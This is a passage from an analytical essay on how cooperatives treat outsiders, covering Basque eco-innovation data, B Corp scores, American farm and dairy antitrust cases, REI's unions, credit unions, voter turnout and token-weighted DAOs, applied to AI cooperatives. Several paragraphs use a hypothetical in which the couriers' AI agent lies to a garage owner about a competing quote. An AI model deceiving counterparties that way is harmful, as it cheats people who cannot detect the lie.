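Basterretxea and colleagues then looked only at establishments that had introduced an eco-innovation, and controlled for size, exports, research spending and public funding. Being a cooperative had no significant effect on any of the ten environmental benefits in the survey. This comparison can't show whether cooperatives are more likely to introduce an eco-innovation, because it leaves out the establishments that hadn't introduced one.

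The firms' reasons for eco-innovating are better evidence of concern for outsiders. More than 70% of the firms cited existing environmental regulation, and cooperatives were no more likely than other firms to cite voluntary good practice. Basterretxea and colleagues criticize a common assumption in writing on cooperatives, that they must be greener because "concern for community" is one of their principles. They say the most influential works that make this assumption offer no evidence for it. They also found that cooperatives were significantly more likely than other firms to report a lack of finance as an obstacle to innovation. Electric cooperatives have the same difficulty in replacing coal.

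The earlier studies they review had mixed results. Most of those on Chinese farming found that cooperative members were more likely to farm in greener ways, such as using less fertiliser and pesticide. A study of 251 Spanish wine firms found no significant difference between cooperatives and other firms.

In *Ownership design for a sustainable economy*, Stranahan and Kelly (2020) tried to separate the effect of employee ownership from that of a stated mission. They used scores from the nonprofit B Lab to compare three groups of 20 American firms. Two of the groups consisted of B Corps, companies that commit to social and environmental goals and are certified by B Lab.

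| Group | Average environmental score | Average worker score |
|---|---|---|
| Employee-owned B Corps | 23.06 | 43.27 |
| Other B Corps | 22.45 | 21.93 |
| Ordinary firms | 7 | 19 |

Among the B Corps, employee-owned firms scored almost twice as high as the others on their treatment of workers, but almost the same on the environment. Employee ownership was associated with a large benefit to the owners, but no measurable environmental benefit to everyone else.

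Stranahan and Kelly also examined 20 employee-owned firms with no obvious mission. They gave firms a point for each of four things: an environmental mission statement, an environmental certificate, carbon offsets, and status as a B Corp or benefit corporation. These 20 firms averaged 0.45 points, and 15 got none, while the employee-owned B Corps averaged 2.6. The scores exaggerate the difference because every B Corp automatically gets one point, without which their average would be about 1.6. The scores also reflect what firms publicise rather than how much they pollute.

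The samples are small, and many of the firms are employee-owned through share plans that may give staff little say in how the company is run. Stranahan and Kelly write for a campaign that promotes employee ownership, so their admission that it does not by itself improve environmental performance is more believable. They argue that the value of employee ownership lies in preserving a founder's mission after the founder leaves, but their direct comparison of what happens after a sale covers only two pairs of companies.

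### From power plants to AI

The electric cooperatives' record applies most directly to the electricity that AI systems use. A unit of power from a coal plant does the same damage whether a household or a member-owned AI service buys it.

Schneider's proposed AI service for American universities would also have two levels, like the electric cooperatives. Students who wanted cleaner servers would have to persuade their universities, which would then have to persuade the cooperative, and a long supply contract could prevent all three from switching. The Inference Cooperative has a simpler structure and uses other people's servers, so it has no power plant to pay off and can change supplier. If it borrowed to buy its own processors, it could become tied to old equipment, as the supply cooperatives have.

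The comparison is much less useful for understanding deception. Coal seems to have cost many members money in recent years, so better governance could have helped both them and outsiders. The couriers, however, gain from lying to the garage owner. Regulation, the driver that Basque firms cited most, also works better on smoke, which an inspector can measure, than on small lies that victims seldom discover.

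A stated mission might help the garage owner more than ownership does. Couriers who set up their cooperative with a public commitment to honest dealing would probably be more willing than most to give up the $60. But the B Corps' scores can't show whether a mission changes how owners behave or mainly attracts people who would have behaved well without one. If it mainly attracts such people, adding a promise of honesty to an existing cooperative's rules would do little to help him.

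## How cooperatives have treated competitors, customers and employees outside the membership

Most of the people coal smoke reaches never deal with a cooperative's members. In a market, members deal with outsiders directly, and one side often gains at the other's expense, as happened when the couriers' agent lied to the garage owner. Dairy farmers want to sell butter at a high price. Members who shop at their own store want low prices, and the store can charge less if it pays its staff less. Courts, regulators and unions have left detailed records of several such conflicts.

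### Farmers who sell together

Competing sellers who agree on a price normally break American antitrust law. The *Capper-Volstead Act* (1922) partially exempts farmers by letting them process and sell what they grow through a joint association, provided that it works for its members' benefit as producers. The association must also either limit each member to one vote, however much capital they put in, or pay dividends of no more than 8% a year on that capital. It may sell for non-members too, but the value of those sales may not exceed the value of what it sells for members.

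Schiller (2022), in the federal court ruling *Winn-Dixie Stores, Inc. v. Eastern Mushroom Marketing Cooperative*, quotes the Supreme Court's explanation that farmers were in a "particularly harsh economic position" and needed more strength against processors and distributors. When farmers face a stronger buyer, joint selling can also help the public. Suppose the only creamery within reach can resell each tank of milk for $80. Farmers supply 30 tanks a week at $50 each, or 50 tanks at $70 each. The creamery prefers to pay $50, because it earns $900 on 30 tanks at a profit of $30 each, but only $500 on 50 tanks at a profit of $10 each. If a cooperative refuses to sell for less than $70, the creamery can either pay that price and earn $500 or buy no milk and earn nothing. If it pays, the farmers are better off, and 50 tanks reach the market instead of 30.

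Without a dominant buyer, growers can use the same power to the public's disadvantage. Suppose a crate of mushrooms costs $8 to grow and sells for $10. If the growers agree to raise the price by 8%, their profit per crate rises from $2.00 to $2.80, and their total profit increases unless sales fall by more than about 29%.

The higher price also gives every grower a reason to grow more. Non-members can charge it without paying dues or holding back their own crop, so at first a sellers' cooperative helps its competitors. But their extra mushrooms push the price back down. To keep the price up, the cooperative has to limit supply, including what non-members sell.

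The Capper-Volstead Act requires the Secretary of Agriculture to stop an association that restrains trade so much that prices are "unduly enhanced", but it doesn't define the phrase, and the Secretary's department also promotes farming. The department's guide *Antitrust Status of Farmer Cooperatives* says farmers also lose their antitrust protection if they collude with non-producers or act without a legitimate business purpose.

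### Mushrooms, milk and eggs

The Eastern Mushroom Marketing Cooperative tried to limit other people's supply within months of opening in January 2001. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2004), its members had more than 60% of American sales of common table mushrooms, and one of their first acts was to agree to raise prices by an average of about 8%. The cooperative then bought four mushroom farms that could grow about 29 million pounds a year. It resold them almost immediately, at a total loss of more than $1.2 million, and put a clause in each deed that banned growing mushrooms on the land. It spent another $1.2 million on options over two more farms, which let it impose a ten-year ban there. The cooperative boasted to members that it had taken over 50 million pounds a year out of production.

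The U.S. Department of Justice concluded that the bans in the mushroom cooperative's land deals were meant to keep non-members from competing. The Act lets farmers set their own prices, but it does not let them shut down other people's farms. The cooperative agreed to remove the bans and impose no new ones, but it could still set minimum prices. The department's *Final Judgment* took effect without a trial or a ruling on any fact, so the cooperative never had to admit or disprove the allegations. In The Produce News' *Justice investigation clears mushroom group*, the cooperative's spokesman played down the land deals, and the article credits the cooperative with keeping 60 small farms profitable.

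In 2022 a jury found that the cooperative had conspired to raise mushroom prices, but that this had not affected the prices paid by one buyer, the supermarket chain Winn-Dixie, according to Edgeworth Economics' *Edgeworth Clients EMMC and Mushroom Growers Found Not Liable*. Edgeworth's economists worked for the growers. Winn-Dixie received nothing. Justia's *Winn Dixie Stores v. Eastern Mushroom Marketing Cooperative Inc* (2023) records that an appeals court upheld the verdict in August 2023. The court replaced that opinion with an amended one in December. The harm to farmers who might have bought the closed farms is therefore easier to establish than any harm to shoppers, since the bans were in public land records, while the 8% is only what the members agreed to charge.

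Dairy cooperatives paid farmers to stop producing. From 2003 to 2010 the National Milk Producers Federation, a trade group, ran a scheme in which farmers named the sum they would accept to slaughter their herds. The federation then paid those whose bids it accepted, as Fassler explains in The Counter. Milk supplies were growing and prices were falling at the time, according to Natzke in *NMPF reaches $220 million settlement agreement over CWT herd retirement program*.

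Consumers sued and settled for $52 million in 2016, according to Dairy Herd Management's *$220 Million Settlement Reached in CWT anti-trust case*. The National Milk Producers Federation (2019) announced a further $220 million settlement with retailers and other companies that had bought butter and cheese directly from the cooperatives. Food Engineering's *Butter and cheese class action lawsuit settled* notes that the defendants deny wrongdoing and that the court did not decide who was right. American law triples antitrust damages, so even a defendant that expects to win may prefer to settle.

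The federation's president defended the scheme to cut the supply of milk by saying that two Secretaries of Agriculture had praised it. The Act relies on the Secretary to protect buyers from unduly high prices, but if two Secretaries did praise the scheme, the regulator may share the members' point of view.

In 2023, a jury found that four defendants in the egg industry and others had conspired to restrict the supply of eggs, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2024). They allegedly did this partly through a certification scheme that required more space for hens and stopped farms from topping up their flocks. The extra space may have been good for the hens. The jury awarded Kraft and three other food companies $17.7 million, which the law tripled to about $53 million, Just Food reports. The judge later let the award stand, according to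 Law360's *Kraft Foods Global, Inc. et al v. United Egg Producers, Inc*. But in 2019, another jury had rejected similar claims from 12 supermarkets, PYMNTS reports.

The egg case is a weak test of cooperatives because two of the defendants, Cal-Maine and Rose Acre, were egg companies, and the department describes United Egg Producers as a trade association. It does show that investor-owned sellers also want high prices. In 2026, Cal-Maine, a publicly traded company, and other producers settled separate allegations that they had manipulated a benchmark for egg prices, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ and States Settle Egg Price-Fixing Allegations with Civil Conduct Remedies*.

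Lawsuits also give a biased picture because cooperatives don't get sued for charging fair prices. In *Market power, markup volatility and the role of cooperatives*, Lee and Van Cayseele (2024) compared markups, a measure of how far prices exceed costs, across Italian fruit, vegetable and dairy businesses from 2007 to 2014. They found no consistent difference between cooperatives and other firms, so sellers' cooperatives don't always overcharge. The American cases show what some of them do when they control much of the supply, and the law gives them more freedom to try this than it gives companies.

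### When the cooperative is the buyer

The garage owner sells to the couriers, so he is closer to a farmer who is underpaid for milk. In *Othart Dairy v DFA* (2023), several dairies accused two cooperatives, Dairy Farmers of America and Select Milk Producers, of conspiring to hold down milk payments to farmers in the American Southwest. The cooperatives allegedly did this partly by sharing confidential pay data, according to Dairy Producer's *Southwest Dairy Farmers Win $34 Million Settlement in DFA, Select Antitrust Case*. They denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $34.4 million and dissolve their joint marketing agency. Mealey's *Dairy Cooperatives Will Pay $34.4M* (2025) reports that a judge gave the settlement final approval in December 2025.

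A dairy cooperative exists to get farmers a good price, so if the allegations were true, these cooperatives failed their own members rather than exploiting outsiders. But the alleged method would also suit members who wanted to exploit their suppliers, such as couriers who pooled their records of what garages had accepted. The cost of a lawsuit against the dairies could be spread across a large group of farmers with years of losses, while a garage that lost $60 would have to find other victims before it could share the cost.

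### Supermarkets that belong to their customers

Customers who own a shop have a direct reason to want low prices, and their shop can also help people who never use it. Suppose a town's only supermarket charges $60 for a basket of food that costs it $40. A cooperative opens and sells the same basket to anyone for $42. To keep its customers, the supermarket has to cut its price to about $42, which saves them nearly $18 a basket. The fertiliser cooperatives Hansmann describes gave American farmers a similar alternative.

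The benefit depends on the cooperative charging close to cost. If it charged $58, customers of the old supermarket would save only about $2. Italy is a good place to see whether cooperatives do charge close to cost, because consumer cooperatives are large there. In 2009 they made up nine of its 30 largest retailers and had more than seven million members.

Duarte, Magnolfi and Roncoroni (2025), in *The Competitive Conduct of Consumer Cooperatives*, tested whether consumer-owned supermarkets behave like firms that maximise profit. They used a structural model to estimate how customers respond to prices and what goods cost, then compared actual prices with those that a given goal would produce. They found no significant departure from profit maximisation, and suggest that weak governance may let managers pursue goals other than the members' welfare.

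This is strong evidence that ownership makes little difference, at least to prices. Cooperatives that price like other chains can still help non-members by adding a competitor, but so would another investor-owned chain. Duarte and colleagues also calculated that if the cooperatives gave even a little weight to consumers' welfare, the gain to consumers would be comparable to the cooperatives' regulatory advantages. The public does not seem to be getting this fair return for the favourable treatment it gives them.

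In theory, cooperatives could do better. *Welfare enhancing coordination in consumer cooperatives under mixed oligopoly* (2015) considers markets in which a few ordinary firms compete with cooperatives. In its model, when each extra unit costs more to supply than the last, cooperatives add more to society's welfare if they act for all consumers together, because they then hold back their output, which moves the market closer to the ideal. But this requires cooperatives to pursue their customers' interests, and the Italian ones apparently don't.

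### REI's staff and its members

REI, an American chain of outdoor equipment shops, belongs to its customers, who elect the board. Employees do not get a vote by working there, and those who join as customers are a tiny share of the millions of members. Staff began voting to unionise in 2022. By May 2026, 11 of the 195 stores had unions, according to REI (2026).

In 2025 the union proposed two candidates for REI's board. The board's nominating committee left both off the ballot and put forward three of its own, GearJunkie reports. The union then asked members to withhold their votes, and none of the three got enough support to be elected. Nonprofit Quarterly's *REI Co-op Members Back Workers, Reject Board-Imposed Candidate Slate* gives the union's estimate that about 115,000 people withheld their votes. REI had not published a count since 2019, when about 65,500 members voted.

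A few months later REI agreed to negotiate with all the unionised stores under one national structure. It also agreed to give staff at those stores the raises and bonuses they had missed for 2022 to 2024, and the unions' labour-law charges ended. The members' revolt probably helped the staff, though the charges may also have put pressure on REI. In return, the union temporarily stopped commenting in public on the talks and on board elections, according to KNKX (2026). This cut staff off from the members just as the next election approached. In February 2026 members elected two new directors and re-elected a third, REI announced.

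That same week, staff at the 11 stores voted on a proposed contract, and 98.5% rejected it. Further talks failed in March. In April, members of Congress wrote in a Labor Caucus letter (2026) that the two sides seemed no closer to a deal, four years after the first union election. The union then called a boycott of REI's anniversary sale in May. Bloomberg Law's *REI Union Workers Initiate Consumer Boycott Over Stalled Talks* (2026) reported that the union accused REI of insisting on terms that would stop more workers from joining, and claimed the support of 70,000 members. Staff at a San Diego store voted to unionise later that month but voted against the union in a rerun election in August, REI reported.

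REI's members used their votes to help people who had none, as supporters of member ownership would hope. But they gave up almost nothing by withholding their votes, whereas higher wages might mean higher prices or smaller member rewards. They also couldn't put the union's candidates on the board, because the committee controlled the ballot. We can't tell from this episode whether an investor-owned chain would have treated its staff better or worse. It does show that staff at a consumer cooperative have an unusual opportunity, because the people they serve every day also elect the board.

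### Banks that belong to their customers

Banks can harm outsiders by taking risks that someone else pays for. Suppose a bank has $10 million from its owners and $90 million in deposits, which a public insurer guarantees. It can make a bet that is equally likely to gain or lose $30 million. If it wins, the owners gain $30 million. If it loses, they lose their $10 million and the insurer covers the other $20 million. On average the owners gain $10 million and the insurer loses $10 million, although the bet itself has an average return of zero.

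Shareholders can collect the gain from a successful bet in dividends or by selling their shares. Members of a credit union, a bank owned by the people who save and borrow there, cannot sell their stake at a profit. Gains reach them slowly, mostly as slightly better interest rates, so they have less reason to want the bet. Managers who own no shares also have little reason to make it.

The incentive is weaker but doesn't disappear. In 2009 American regulators took over U.S. Central and WesCorp, which provided financial services to other credit unions, after the two lost heavily on mortgage securities. The remaining credit unions had to pay special charges to help cover the cost. Like the electricity supply cooperatives, the two failed institutions were only indirectly connected to the ordinary members whose money was at risk.

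The same reasoning applies to AI developers. Investors in a company that rushes out a powerful model may make a fortune if it succeeds, but if the model's agents break into other people's systems, those people bear much of the damage. Members of a cooperative who only use its model would gain less from fast growth, so they might be more willing to wait. But they would still want a capable model soon. A cooperative of developers who expected to profit from selling their model would have much the same incentive to rush as investors.

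### Choosing who may join

The Capper-Volstead exemption gives farmers' cooperatives a reason to exclude people who do not farm, despite the principle of open membership. Schiller explains that a single non-farming member is enough for a cooperative to lose its protection. The mushroom cooperative lost its exemption in 2009 partly because one voting member was a distributor. The cooperative argued that the breach was trivial because the same people owned the distributor and a mushroom farm, but the judge disagreed.

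The rule has a good purpose, which is to stop middlemen from using a farmers' exemption to fix prices. But it also means that a cooperative loses the exemption if it gives shoppers or supermarkets a vote on the prices it charges them. A farmers' cooperative organised like Subvert, with seats for several groups, would have to give up the exemption, which makes joint selling legally safe. The exemption therefore favours cooperatives whose members are all on the same side of a bargain.

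Residents of a housing cooperative jointly own the building and choose new members one at a time. In New York, their boards have long been able to turn away a buyer without giving a reason. Members have a legitimate interest in the choice because they share the building's costs and have to cover for a neighbour who cannot pay. Discrimination laws still apply, but a buyer who receives no explanation will have trouble proving discrimination. The rejected buyer loses a home, and the board is accountable only to existing members.

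An online chat service has less reason than a housing cooperative to be selective, because one subscriber's unpaid bill doesn't threaten anyone else's home. A group that buys its own processors with a shared loan would be more like a housing cooperative, because its members would depend on one another's payments and compete for limited computing time. They might start to prefer applicants who resemble themselves.

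### The AI cooperatives these resemble

The likely harm depends on what the members want and who has to provide it.

| Cooperative | What members want | Outsiders who may lose | Closest AI cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers who sell together | High prices | Buyers and competing farmers | Creators or data contributors who license jointly |
| Customers who own a shop | Low prices and good service | Staff | Users who share an AI service |
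| Savers and borrowers | Safe savings and cheap loans | Insurers, and people who cannot join | Users who fund an AI developer |
| Residents who own a building | Reliable neighbours | Rejected applicants | Users who share scarce computing capacity |

Writers or musicians who licensed their work to AI developers through a single seller would have the strongest conflict with outsiders, but they would also have a good argument for selling jointly. A few large companies buy most training material, much as the one creamery bought all the milk, so creators who bargain alone may get very little. But a joint price set for the richest developers could be too high for public projects such as Switzerland's Apertus. American creators would also need a legal basis for joint pricing other than the Capper-Volstead Act, which covers only farmers.

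People who sell their data together would find it harder to raise the price than the mushroom growers did. The growers could close a rival farm, but a data cooperative cannot stop similar people from selling similar data. Acemoglu and colleagues' work on shared information implies that such data may be almost as useful to the buyer. If the cooperative did manage to restrict supply, some outsiders would benefit, as non-member mushroom farmers did not, because the data its members withheld could not reveal anything about their neighbours.

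A general chat service such as the Inference Cooperative is more like a shop that belongs to its customers. Its members have no reason to keep prices high, and it could put some pressure on larger providers if it grew and kept charging close to cost. It employs few people whom it could underpay. The workers most comparable to REI's staff are those who label training data or maintain servers for its suppliers. Members would find these workers harder to help than a cashier, because they work for other companies, often in other countries.

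The couriers buy repairs together, so their gain comes directly from the garages. None of the cooperatives in these cases was accused of inventing offers from competitors, so the cases are better evidence of what members want than of how an AI agent would get it for them. They also suggest that a garage owner would need contact with the couriers, organised support and knowledge of his loss to benefit from their votes. REI's staff met members at the till, belonged to a union and knew that they had missed their raises. The garage owner works alone and thinks he matched a genuine quote, so he has no complaint to bring to the couriers.

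## How many members take part, and who decides when most do not

Even if the garage owner found out about the lie and complained, only the couriers who voted could help him, and in most large cooperatives very few members vote. The models of Kwok and colleagues and of Broccardo and colleagues leave this problem out, because every owner in them votes and voting takes no effort.

### Why members stay at home

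Let p be the chance that one vote decides the outcome, B what the member gains if the better side wins, and C the cost of voting, including the time it takes to find out what the vote is about. A member who cares only about the result votes when

pB > C.

If n other people vote, each is equally likely to choose either side, and a coin toss settles ties, the chance p that one member's vote changes the result is roughly 0.4/√n. With 400 other voters, that is 2%. If a better board would save each member $100 (B), the expected gain from voting, pB, is only $2. A member who values the evening and the drive at $40 therefore has reason to stay at home. The better board would have to save that member more than $2,000 to make the trip worthwhile.

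Members have even less reason to vote in most elections. If each of the 400 has a 60% chance of choosing the favourite, p falls to about one in 176,000 and pB to less than a tenth of a cent. In May 2026, a candidate won a seat on the board of La Plata Electric in Colorado by 1,175 votes to 1,117 (LPEA, 2026). Few elections are closer, yet any one of those voters could have stayed at home without changing the result. Another seat had only one candidate, so p was zero.

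Electric cooperatives often make voting harder than it needs to be. Henson (2025), in *Energy Democracy in Action*, describes an Illinois cooperative whose members must attend an evening annual meeting to vote. Fewer than half of Montana's electric cooperatives allowed voting by mail, according to Public News Service's *Biggest Hurdle for MT Electric Co-Ops* (2019). Smith found a Georgia cooperative that serves seven counties but holds its election at a single church, midweek, for an hour and a half.

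This weakens one of the better arguments for member ownership, because having many owners reduces what each pays for a safeguard but also gives each less reason to vote for it. In the earlier example, 250,000 selfish owners approved a $1 million safeguard because each gained $5 and paid $4. But even in a close vote among that many people, p is about 0.0008, so with a net gain of $1, a member's expected gain from voting for the safeguard is less than a tenth of a cent.

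The same condition suggests who will vote. In a close election with 400 other voters, a contractor who would lose $50,000 of work under a new board has a pB of $1,000 and will vote. A member who cares about outsiders may vote too. If the new board would spare outsiders $1 million of harm from pollution, and the member values each dollar saved by outsiders at one cent, B is $10,000 and pB is $200. A member who has $100 at stake and doesn't care about outsiders won't vote. Low turnout therefore leaves decisions to people with a lot at stake and people who care about others, and how outsiders are treated depends on which group is larger.

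### How many members vote

In more than 70% of American electric cooperatives, fewer than 10% of members voted in board elections, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Just How Democratic are Rural Electric Cooperatives* (2016), the usual source for turnout. The article gives no sample size, and the government voting records it cites cover 2006 to 2011. There seems to be no newer national count, since Smith and Loeb both relied on this one in 2026. By comparison, Smith notes that even off-year town elections often attract at least 20% of voters.

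The figures for individual cooperatives vary widely. In the table, the 2017 and 2021 figures come from *Grassroots Democracies*, a history of cooperative and public power, and the rest come from the Institute.

| Electric cooperative | Period | Members voting |
|---|---|---|
| Jackson Energy, Kentucky | Average | Just under 3% |
| Roanoke, North Carolina | 2006–2011 | 4% |
| Roanoke, North Carolina | 2021 | About 10% |
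| NineStar Connect, Indiana | 2021 | About 10% |
| Black Warrior, Alabama | 2017 | About 12% |
| Farmer's Electric, Iowa | 2006–2011 | 17% |
| Kauai Island, Hawaii | 2006–2011 | 31% |

One cooperative in Missouri regularly recorded turnout of more than 90%. The Institute suggests that proxies may explain this, because a committee appointed by the board may vote for members who once signed a proxy form but have not returned a ballot in the current election.

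There is less evidence for other kinds of cooperative. The Institute repeats an estimate that between 1% and 5% of cooperative members worldwide vote, which comes partly from the Filene Research Institute, a body that studies credit unions. The estimate is second-hand and not broken down by type of cooperative, so it is only a rough guide to credit unions or building societies. It does fit turnout at the larger organisations described earlier. About 65,500 of REI's millions of members voted in 2019, and little more than 1% of the Dutch shop workers took part in their pension fund's vote.

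Turnout in small, remote electric cooperatives often reaches 20% to 30%, while in those around cities it is often below 5%. One vote counts for more in a small group, and people in small places are more likely to know the candidates. The Inference Cooperative is small, and its first members presumably joined partly because they liked the idea of governing it, so they may vote in large numbers. Low turnout is more likely to become a problem if the cooperative grows and attracts people who just want a cheap chat service.

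### What a few hundred votes can decide

If a cooperative has 10,000 members and 4% of them vote, 201 votes are enough to win. That is 2% of the members.

Low turnout can change the result of a vote because the members who vote aren't a random sample. If they were, and 60% of all members wanted cleaner power, a vote of 400 members would favor it more than 99.9% of the time. But suppose 100 of the 400 voters are employees and their relatives, who all vote the same way, and the other 300 oppose them by two to one. The result is a tie, 200 to 200. If 3,000 other members had voted instead of 300, and split in the same proportion, the employees' side would have lost by 2,000 to 1,100. Smith cites a former congressman's warning that a cooperative's own employees may be numerous enough at a poorly attended meeting to choose every director.

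Directors can also use the votes of members who stay away. Rappahannock Electric in Virginia has more than 170,000 members. It mails them proxy forms, which let them pass their vote to somebody else, and enters those who return one in a prize draw. If a member leaves the form blank, the board gets the vote. In 2021 a challenger won 3,613 members' votes, more than twice as many as anyone else, but the board gave its 6,049 proxies to the candidate in third place, who took the seat. According to *Grassroots Democracies*, the incumbents seem especially hostile to candidates who want to cut carbon emissions. Members' indifference probably harmed outsiders in this case, because it let the board defeat candidates who wanted to pollute less.

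Some boards mainly look after themselves. At Tri-County Electric in South Carolina, directors were paying themselves at least $45,000 a year for a part-time job. In 2017 they put six of their relatives on the nine-member committee that chose who could stand for election. *Democracy and Dysfunction* (Jeter, Thomas and Wells, 2018) extends an old complaint about large companies, that their owners do not control them, to electric cooperatives. Directors like these cost members money but have no particular reason to treat outsiders well or badly.

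Low turnout can also help people who want to protect outsiders. Interlochen Public Radio (2026) reports that first-time candidates in Michigan were running for cooperative boards to get more renewable power built locally. They need only a few hundred supporters to win where few people vote. If the Inference Cooperative's later subscribers join for the price and ignore its meetings, its idealistic early members could keep setting the rules. Outsiders would then probably be better off than if everyone voted.

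But a small group of reformers has to find those few hundred votes. Randy Wilson, a folk singer, ran for the board of Jackson Energy in 2009, the first challenger to a sitting director in the cooperative's 71 years. He wanted it to lend members money for insulation and similar improvements, and the area to depend less on coal. The annual meeting had a gospel band, antique cars and a skydiver, but fewer than 2% of members voted, and he lost by 740 to 151, with hundreds of proxies against him. "The only thing on their mind was that damned electric bill," he told the Institute about the voters, who had not talked to him about coal miners or the environment. The cooperative soon banned proxies and began offering the loans. Wilson got part of what he wanted despite losing, perhaps because the loans also cut members' bills.

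### Drivers who could only advise

High turnout does not give members much control if the people they elect have little power. The Drivers Cooperative began in New York in 2020 as a driver-owned rival to Uber and Lyft. Khafagy (2024), in *The Rise and Fall of NYC's Driver-Owned Ride-Share*, reports that its drivers elected a Driver Board, which could approve new members and set rules for drivers but could only advise a separate board of directors on money and most other matters.

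In a May 2023 letter, 16 members of the Driver Board told the directors that they had lost confidence in the cooperative's president and accused him of financial mismanagement. One of them later said that nothing happened and that drivers seemed powerless. The directors denied that the company was losing money, defended the president's record and said that the letter did not reflect the view of most members. The president later stepped down, but talks on merging the two boards collapsed that December. Two officers then declared a 90-day state of emergency and extended their own terms by three years, although the bylaws mention no such power. According to an anonymous member of the Driver Board, the promised elections had not taken place by September 2024.

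Drivers who took part also gave up time they could have spent earning money. The Driver Board met weekly, sometimes for hours. One elected driver resigned after asking the cooperative to pay members for their time. The president told Khafagy that the cooperative had since begun paying them $30 an hour, but another member said in 2024 that he had never received anything.

The dispute was about pay, money and control and barely involved the disabled passengers, who had no vote, so it can't show whether a stronger Driver Board would have treated them better or worse. But drivers who could not settle their own grievances by voting had little chance of using their votes to protect anyone else.

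### Votes that come with tokens

Some projects that promise "user-owned AI" base votes on how many tokens people hold, instead of giving each person one vote. These tokens are digital assets that people can buy and sell. NEAR, a blockchain project that promotes user-owned AI, first tried one person, one vote. House of Stake, NEAR's current governing body, lists low turnout among that system's problems. Holders now get votes by locking up their tokens, which means they can't sell them for a time.

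House of Stake reports that only 425 addresses had locked any tokens by 23 March 2026, and that 139 of them had delegated their votes to another address. One person can control several addresses, so the number of people may be smaller. Some delegates gathered a lot of voting power and hardly used it.

A vote in the summer of 2026 shows how this can affect people without tokens. Developers had been receiving 30% of the fees people paid to use their programs on NEAR's network. House of Stake decided to destroy all the fees instead, which benefits token holders by making the remaining tokens scarcer. According to The Defiant's *NEAR governance votes to scrap developer gas rebate*, 46 votes carrying 4.66 million units of voting power beat two votes carrying 1,819. NEAR's co-founder argued that the change would simplify the system. A business can also cut what it pays its suppliers without wronging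 them. Still, developers lost income through a decision they could vote on only if they had locked tokens.

Votes are similarly concentrated in other organisations run this way, known as DAOs (decentralised autonomous organisations). *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, by Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, examines 48 DAOs with large treasuries, most of them in finance. In 32 of the 36 that require holders to register before voting, holders had registered less than half of the eligible tokens. The paper also cites earlier research which found that in most DAOs, three accounts held more than half of the voting power used. At Uniswap, a currency exchange, the top voter was the venture capital firm a16z, according to The Defiant's *ECB Study Concludes DeFi DAOs Aren't as Decentralized as They Claim*.

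Vana, where people pool personal data for training AI, is closer to a data cooperative. Winn reports in *Vana is letting users own a piece of the AI models* that it has more than a million contributors. Vana's *What are DataDAOs* explains that a person's voting power in its data pools depends on how many tokens they hold. One pool of Spotify users voted 99.48% in favour of selling their listening data to a company that makes AI-generated music, according to the Vana Foundation's *Spotify Users Vote to Sell Their Data*. The announcement does not give the number of voters, so the 99.48% could represent most contributors or very few. Musicians who compete with AI-generated songs had no vote unless they belonged to the pool.

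These projects resemble investor-owned firms more than cooperatives, whatever they are called. Weighting votes by tokens gives large holders a reason to vote, since their p is high. But it also allows the problem in the earlier example, where an owner with 51% of the shares could reject a safeguard that 300,000 others wanted.

### Whether low turnout makes things worse for outsiders

Electric cooperatives are the best available test, because they vary in turnout and their pollution reaches non-members. Smith's argument that low turnout has helped keep cooperatives on coal is based on individual cases. No study seems to compare turnout with emissions across many cooperatives, although the records the Institute obtained from the U.S. Department of Agriculture might make one possible.

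Some of the cases support Smith. Kauai's cooperative, with 31% turnout, was getting nearly 40% of its energy from renewable sources by 2016. Farmer's Electric in Iowa, with 17% turnout, had more solar power per customer than any other American utility. But electricity on the island of Kauai was extremely expensive, so the cooperative's members had an unusually strong selfish reason to try something else. The cooperative's board chair says turnout rises when prices are high or an issue is contentious. High prices could therefore have caused both the turnout and the renewable power.

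Other cases don't fit this pattern. The Institute praises Roanoke for helping poor members save energy, which also reduces pollution, yet Roanoke's turnout averaged 4%. At NineStar, in Indiana, turnout in 2021 was three times the previous record, and the board gained four new directors. But NineStar must buy 95% of its power from one supplier until 2060, so even a unanimous vote could do little about most of its emissions.

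Members can also take part in ways that hurt outsiders. *Re-Member-ing the Electric Cooperative* (Farrell, Grimley and Stumo-Langer, 2016) reports that electric cooperatives got more than a million members to send the government comments opposing limits on carbon emissions. One cooperative in Ohio collected 2,246 comments, more than twice the number of members who usually vote in its board elections. The cooperatives organised the campaign, so the comments may reflect what managers wanted as much as what members thought. American Experiment, which opposes Minnesota's renewable-energy rules, reports in *Minnesota’s Biggest Electric Co-op Rejects Green Activists for Board* that members of the state's largest electric cooperative voted against candidates who campaigned for clean energy.

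The evidence does not establish that low turnout generally harms outsiders. Low turnout is more likely to harm them when a board is blocking something that would benefit both members and outsiders, such as cheap renewable power.

### Satisfied members and the power to dismiss

One explanation for low turnout is that members are content. Southern Changes' *A Question of Power* recounts that when critics accused a Mississippi electric cooperative of shutting out poor Black members, its manager called their absence "a vote of confidence in the board". The board chair of Kauai's cooperative says this explanation would be convenient for directors to believe, but members may also feel powerless or unable to judge the candidates. Some members don't know they have a vote. The Nation's *Economic Democracy and the Billion-Dollar Co-op* says that members of electric cooperatives often think they are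 only customers.

Black Warrior is a good test of the manager's theory. It held no board election for more than 60 years because the rules required 5% of members to attend the annual meeting and too few came, so the board reappointed itself. In 2017, after a lawsuit and a campaign by members, it let people vote by post and counted their ballots towards the 5%. About 3,000 members voted by post and 100 in person, and they elected three new directors. The earlier low turnout was therefore at least partly due to the difficulty of voting. Even members who are satisfied with a service may be using one that harms other people.

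A better defence of low turnout is that members need only be able to dismiss their managers when something goes badly wrong. Members managed this at Tri-County after a newspaper revealed the directors' pay in 2018. About 1,600 of them petitioned for a special meeting and voted overwhelmingly to remove the board, which resigned within days. Members had less success at Pedernales in Texas, the largest electric cooperative in the country. Newspaper reports and lawsuits in 2007 exposed how much its managers were making, but every director up for re-election that summer kept their seat. The board president and general manager agreed to leave only after prosecutors and state legislators had begun to investigate.

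In both cases, members revolted over what had happened to their own money. The threat of dismissal might stop a manager from cheating members, but a manager whose agent saves each courier $60 by lying has little reason to fear dismissal.

### Making it easier to vote

AI tools could lower C by summarising proposals, comparing candidates or even casting votes on a member's instructions. The closest evidence in these cases comes from online voting, which is simpler. NineStar had record turnout after it introduced online and early voting, and Roanoke's turnout rose to about 10% after it introduced online voting and virtual meetings. These changes seem to have helped, but about nine in ten members still didn't vote, and Roanoke's sitting directors all kept their seats unopposed.

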